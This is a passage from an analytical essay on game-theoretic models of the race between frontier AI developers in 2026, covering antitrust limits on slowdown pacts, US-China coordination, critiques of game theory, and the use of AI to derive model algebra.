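The writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who seldom agree about technology companies, have both objected that a slowdown would protect the profits of the leading companies. Amodei gives critics some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A deal is more likely to last if it doesn't hurt those who sign it, but a cartel would also benefit its members.

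In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the objection depends on how much each firm's progress hurts its rival. With the figures used earlier (*a* = 2, *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), two firms that faced no danger would get 0.5 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so only the danger could persuade them to slow down. If *b* is 2.5 instead, so that each firm's progress hurts its rival more than it helps itself, pacing is worth about 0.31 and racing about 0.29. The firms would then want to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe.

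Fudenberg and Koh rule out the second case by assuming that *a* is larger than *b*. They also leave out the cost of development, which gives real companies another reason to welcome a slower race. So the objection may be right about the companies' motives. Asking them wouldn't settle the matter, because a company protecting its profits would also talk about safety.

However, a selfish motive doesn't make the danger smaller, and a rule can be designed to limit how much incumbents gain from it. A limit that applies only at the frontier lets followers catch up, which erodes the leaders' advantage. A rule that made every small developer pay for audits and resident evaluators would strengthen that advantage. If the limit rises as safety research advances, and someone other than the companies decides when, the companies can't keep it low just to save money. An agreement that also fixed prices or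 divided up customers would do nothing for safety and would support the critics' case.

Competition law is a related obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay better products looks much like the agreements that antitrust law exists to prevent. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that qualifying research ventures and standard-setting are judged by a *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. That leaves some room for safety standards. But Gan also cites a law firm's warning that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, though its commitments don't address the speed of development.

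Antitrust law may therefore lead companies to choose agreements that do little to slow the race, because these are the safest to sign. Amodei's answer is government support. If Congress sets the limit, companies can obey the law without having to agree with each other on how fast to go. Gan's model includes neither prices nor demand, so it doesn't show that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

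### Developers and governments outside the deal

The Accord's six signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which are among the biggest spenders, or any Chinese developer. Outsiders matter less if they are too slow to catch up even with a deliberately slowed frontier, but Amazon and Microsoft have enough money to buy a great many chips. A US law could cover those two companies, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek.

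Chinese participation is the hardest part of Amodei's plan. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The controls protect the American lead, which gives American companies time to slow down without being overtaken. But the models of unequal states suggest that a country kept behind has less reason to accept a joint limit, so the controls may also make it harder to agree on a slowdown with China.

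Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 invited AI executives to its summit in France and the United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the US and China as moving further apart. In September, Trump hosted Xi Jinping, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

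Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A president who thinks winning is everything and the danger is exaggerated resembles the sceptic in deadlock described earlier. Better verification wouldn't change his mind, because fear that China would cheat isn't his reason for refusing.

Supporters of a slowdown can try to change what Trump believes or the consequences he faces for refusing. Campaigners have chosen the second approach with Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Companies can also adopt the parts of the proposals that don't need Beijing's cooperation, such as embedded evaluators, and a president can support a domestic limit without trusting China if he thinks the American lead is large enough. Trump has so far preferred to let the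 companies police themselves.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute's offer (June) | Anthropic, if others slow down too | Speed of development | Whoever can verify the rivals' restraint | Reputation |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Nobody | Nothing yet | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's first step (September) | Anthropic | Secrecy about safety practices | Embedded evaluators | Reputation |
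| Amodei's second and third steps (September) | Companies in democracies, then governments | Rate of unchecked progress | Embedded evaluators and governments | Depends on the laws and agreements |
| White House Accord (September) | Six companies, voluntarily | Lax safety controls, but not speed | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Reputation |
| Amodei's five principles (November) | Frontier developers, if they become law | Recursive self-improvement and the pace of the frontier | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Whatever penalties the law sets |
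| Altman and Brockman's limits (November) | Companies that agree | How far AI exceeds human ability | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

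## What trained game theorists add and where their models mislead

Most of the disagreement over the 2026 proposals is about how rivals would respond, and game theorists spend years learning to answer that kind of question. The case for bringing more of them into AI policy assumes that strategic claims already steer policy, that the intuitive versions of those claims are often wrong, that trained analysts find the mistakes, and that their findings reach the people who decide. The first two assumptions hold. It is less clear that finding the mistakes takes a specialist, and there is hardly any evidence that decision-makers have changed course because of a formal model.

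### Strategic claims and their usual mistakes

Anthropic cited its rivals' likely behaviour as a reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because he thought China would gain from it. The 1,386 employees who eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier* told the US government that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress.

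People's public reasons may not be their real ones. A politician who would oppose regulation anyway can cite China, and better game theory wouldn't change their vote. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence because the company changed a written commitment, though the argument also suited a company that wanted to keep developing AI.

Four mistakes are common in the intuitive arguments:

- People fix the payoffs by calling the competition a prisoner's dilemma without checking that a lone racer would gain, although a somewhat greater danger makes it a stag hunt.
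- They treat the race as a single move, although firms that see and answer each other's progress can hold a common pace without a contract.
- They assume that openness always helps, although two developers who learn that they are almost level may cut more corners.
- They count a promise as a constraint, although the company that made it often decides for itself whether it still applies.

Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner’s dilemma* (2026) summarises a column by the Estonian technology commentator Kristjan Port. He thinks game theory suggests that a market leader would risk slowing down only if it had an even more powerful model to restrain its competitors. That isn't true in general, because the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model slows down if the danger is high enough, even though it can't restrain its rival. But Port avoids the mistake of treating the dilemma as a single-move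 game. He points out that parties who expect to meet again can do well by cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

### Who finds the mistakes

Correcting the payoffs didn't require a specialist. Katja Grace did it with a small table and some arithmetic, and so did *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher.

Specialists have added more on questions of information and timing, where intuition is unreliable. Emery and colleagues, two economists and a political scientist, showed that an earlier warning that public information makes a race more dangerous holds only if a small lead is almost enough to win. A policymaker who relied on the earlier result might have favoured secrecy in a race where openness was safer.

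Trained game theorists have also found flaws in their field's standard tools. The textbook way to avoid treating a contest as a single move is to model it as a repeated game, in which every round starts from the same position. *The IAEA Solution* argues that such models leave out the stocks of arms or knowledge that carry over between rounds, which are essential to an arms race.

A lasting lead from one round of cheating can break a deal that would otherwise hold. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual cheating and 1 for being cheated, and suppose a developer values each round 70% as much as the one before. Cooperating forever is worth 3/0.3 = 10. If its rival plays a grim trigger, never cooperating again after being cheated, the developer gets 4 once for cheating and 2 in every later round. That is worth about 8.7, so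 the deal holds. But if the lead from cheating raises the developer's payoff in every later round from 2 to 2.8, cheating is worth about 10.5 and the deal fails.

Formal training doesn't guarantee that someone will check which game they are describing. Fudenberg and Koh list Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. Aschenbrenner has co-written a formal economics paper on existential risk, and Fudenberg and Koh take one of their terms from it. Yet his case for racing relies on the fear of losing, which by itself gives no reason to race against a rival that holds back.

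### How the research reaches decision-makers

Allan Dafoe's career is the most direct link between this research and an AI company. According to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Allan Dafoe*, he was a professor at Yale before 2016 and studied peace between great powers, including reputation and honour as motives for war. He then became the founding director of GovAI, which began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. He also co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when a lagging state gambles on unsafe technology.

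Dafoe wrote in *Select Recorded Talks* that by July 2024 he was overseeing Google DeepMind's work on dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation protocols, and frontier AI strategy and policy. GovAI now lists him as the company's Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance.

A leading developer put someone who has modelled AI races in charge of much of its safety work, but no public record shows that a game-theoretic model changed any of the developer's decisions. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a clause that ties some safeguards to what rivals do, and OpenAI adopted a similar one. Google DeepMind's clause could well have been written by a student of collective action or by an executive worried about losing customers.

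In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh thank Dafoe, the economist Philip Trammell, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, for "helpful conversations". This is evidence that they talked, but not of who influenced whom. Ideas did move from the companies to the economists, since one of Fudenberg and Koh's papers opens with Hassabis and Amodei's Davos interview and the other with Amodei's September essay. Amodei had already proposed embedded evaluators in that essay, so Fudenberg and Koh were supporting an existing plan when they argued for them.

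Some groups try to make the models easier to use. Modeling Cooperation, a team of independent researchers, built a web app for exploring how developers trade safety against performance. The app, which Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) presented in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, implements a model by Dafoe and four co-authors. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* discusses why AI might remain just as risky after a breakthrough that makes safety cheaper, a problem called risk compensation. Emery and colleagues acknowledge relying on the team's notes for some derivations, so the team's work has influenced other researchers, but it is unknown whether the app has helped any official make a decision.

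The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes economic and game theory among the priorities of its Alignment Project, which funds research. But AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is about strategic AI agents and hardly touches on races between companies. For example, it discusses economists' proof that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do should pay the worker a fixed share of the output. AISI points out that the proof assumes the worker can't do anything severely harmful, which we can't assume about a misaligned AI.

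If AI agents could read parts of each other's code, they might make promises that their rivals could check. AISI suggests that a standard way of solving games may be too narrow for such agents, because it rules out commitments they could credibly make. If companies or governments ever let AI agents negotiate for them, some commitment problems in AI races might become easier to solve.

The evidence for access and conversation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for influence. That may be enough to justify the expense, because a few dozen researchers cost almost nothing compared with what AI companies spend. But influence is good only if the advice is good, and a prestigious model with a bad assumption could do more harm than a hunch.

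### Whether game theory teaches distrust

Sonja Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki and director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects to the whole approach. In *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), Amadae argues that game theory teaches people the distrust it assumes.

In the textbook story, two prisoners care only about their own years in jail, not about whether they gave their word or what happens to the other. Amadae describes other ways to reason. A loyal soldier stays silent on principle, and someone who thinks of the pair as a team stays silent for the team's sake. An *assurance seeker* would stay silent if sure that the other would, but confesses for fear that the other will confess. She writes that most game theorists endorse only the prisoner who confesses whatever the other does, so students "learn to limit their horizons regarding legitimate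 action".

The assurance seeker matters most for AI. Assurance seekers confess just as ruthless people do, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. Amadae tests for the difference by asking whether they would still defect if someone guaranteed that the other side would cooperate. An assurance seeker wouldn't, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma. She applies the same test to the Cold War, which was a stag hunt if both superpowers preferred mutual disarmament to being the only one with weapons.

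Good game theorists already ask her question. Fudenberg and Koh built *Racing to Ruin* around Hassabis's answer to a version of it. They conclude that when the risk is high enough, "the problem is coordination, not competition". But an executive loses nothing by giving an answer like Hassabis's.

Formal models can also include honour. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose a developer's payoff falls by 1.5 if it breaks its word to a rival that has kept its own. Racing alone then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Amadae replies that the theory judges outcomes regardless of how they come about, and that in practice modellers choose payoffs they can measure, such as money or years in jail. She is right about much of this literature on the second point. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, firms' payoffs include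 only profit.

In January 2026, she took her critique to a wider audience in *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?*, an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. The accompanying article, *The World That Game Theory Built*, reports her fear that AI systems trained to be perfect strategists will entrench this way of thinking. It also attributes to her the claim that game theory treats one side's gain as the other's loss. That is true only of zero-sum games, and the prisoner's dilemma isn't one.

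Her evidence that teaching causes distrust is weak. She says that her students in Finland, a high-trust society, cooperate when she teaches them the prisoner's dilemma, but she doesn't compare them with similar students before and after a course. Her worry about AI has somewhat better support, since the models that Cobben and colleagues tested nearly always defected when they were given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. This result is a good reason to be careful about reducing a real dispute to a payoff table.

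### Companies and states are not single minds

Almost all the models give each company or country a single set of payoffs, but people within real organisations disagree. For example, employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* while their companies were still racing.

Sometimes no single set of payoffs can describe a group. Suppose three equally powerful factions at a company rank three options:

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
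|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Race | Join a pact | Pause alone |
| Research | Join a pact | Pause alone | Race |
| Legal | Pause alone | Race | Join a pact |

The lawyers like the pact least because they fear an antitrust case. By two votes to one, the company prefers racing to a pact, a pact to pausing alone, and pausing alone to racing. Its preferences go in a circle, so what it does depends on which options come to a vote first. The company therefore has no "true payoffs" for a rival to work out.

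A model that gives each country a single payoff also can't show who within the country gains. If it counts American victory as one prize, for example, it can't show whether most Americans would share in it. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Roger Myerson, who won a Nobel prize for his work in game theory, worries less about which country wins than about power within societies. He expects AI to replace many people who process information for large organisations, which could lead to larger organisations run by fewer people.

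Dafoe's account of technological history suggests a defence of the simpler models. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he says that societies that adopt a powerful new capability tend to outcompete those that don't. If so, the survivors will look as if they had set out to compete, whatever their internal quarrels. This argument is reasonable for many societies over centuries, but weaker for a handful of AI companies over a few years, because competition has little time to weed out the ones that behave differently. Being the most competitive also wouldn't help a developer survive a disaster that destroyed everyone.

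### Chosen numbers and opposite conclusions

Modellers of AI races choose most of their numbers because nobody has measured them. Gan assumes that the prize for commercial leadership is half of everything the labs have at stake. The table shows what happens in the three-lab model when only the size of the prize changes.

| Prize as a share of what is at stake | Computing power for capability research | Probability of disaster |
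|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

Sweet reports that Jason Furman thinks being first will matter only in some areas. Someone who agrees might prefer the top row, where labs hardly race by comparison, though the risk is still enormous.

Other modeling choices can reverse the advice. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that the right policy depends on how long the race lasts. In a long race, under some conditions, society does better if regulators encourage risk-taking instead of safety compliance, even when a disaster harms everyone and not just the careless team. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty between the United States and China would be too unstable to last, but Martin and Kelly use game theory to argue that restraint is rational for both countries.

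Relying on intuition instead is no better. Johnson's argument against a moratorium also depends on how dangerous AI is and how bad it would be to lose, but he gives no figure for either, so readers can't tell which values would change his conclusion. With a formal model, critics can change one number at a time and see whether the conclusion changes.

When game theorists vary a model's assumptions, the direction of a result often stays the same even though its size changes. Across the variations Gan reports, the risk of disaster from racing ranges from 25% to 89%, but under the best common rule it stays below 8%. The finding that a common rule is safer than racing therefore deserves more weight than any particular percentage. But all of these variations assume that safety research makes progress with time.

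### When AI does the algebra

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked all the output. So anyone with a subscription can now get much of the work done that once required a doctorate in economics.

This makes technical skill less scarce, but it doesn't help anyone choose which game to analyse. Someone who asked an AI only to check Tan's equations would learn that they are correct, but not that the result depends on the rival launching anyway. AI models may well become good at criticising assumptions too, but a person would still have to ask for the criticism and be willing to act on it.

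Using AI to derive results also makes it easier to start from a conclusion and choose assumptions to fit it. A lobbyist could ask an AI for assumptions that produce whichever game is convenient, then publish a paper with no mathematical errors. Readers get some protection from tools like Gan's companion web page, where they can run the model with their own numbers.

Claude's maker is one of the companies in the race, which also creates a potential conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that this affected Gan's results. Even so, anyone who uses an AI to study its own developer should repeat the important steps with a competitor's model or by hand.

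### Questions to ask of any model of an AI race

The answers to these questions are usually more informative than the equations:

- Who are the players, and would the people who actually make the decisions share the payoffs that the model gives them?
- What happens if nobody races?
- What does each player know about the others, and can it react before a rival's lead becomes permanent?
- Does the danger end when development stops, or only when safety research catches up?
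- Who could break the agreement, and what would they lose?
- Which assumption would reverse the conclusion if it changed within a plausible range?

Gan uses the model to predict that the White House Accord won't slow the companies that signed it. Embedded evaluators could test this by tracking the share of its computing power that each company spends on capability research. If that share fell sharply and nothing else had changed, that would be evidence against the prediction. If it stayed the same, the model would gain only a little support, because companies that saw no danger in racing would also keep it the same.
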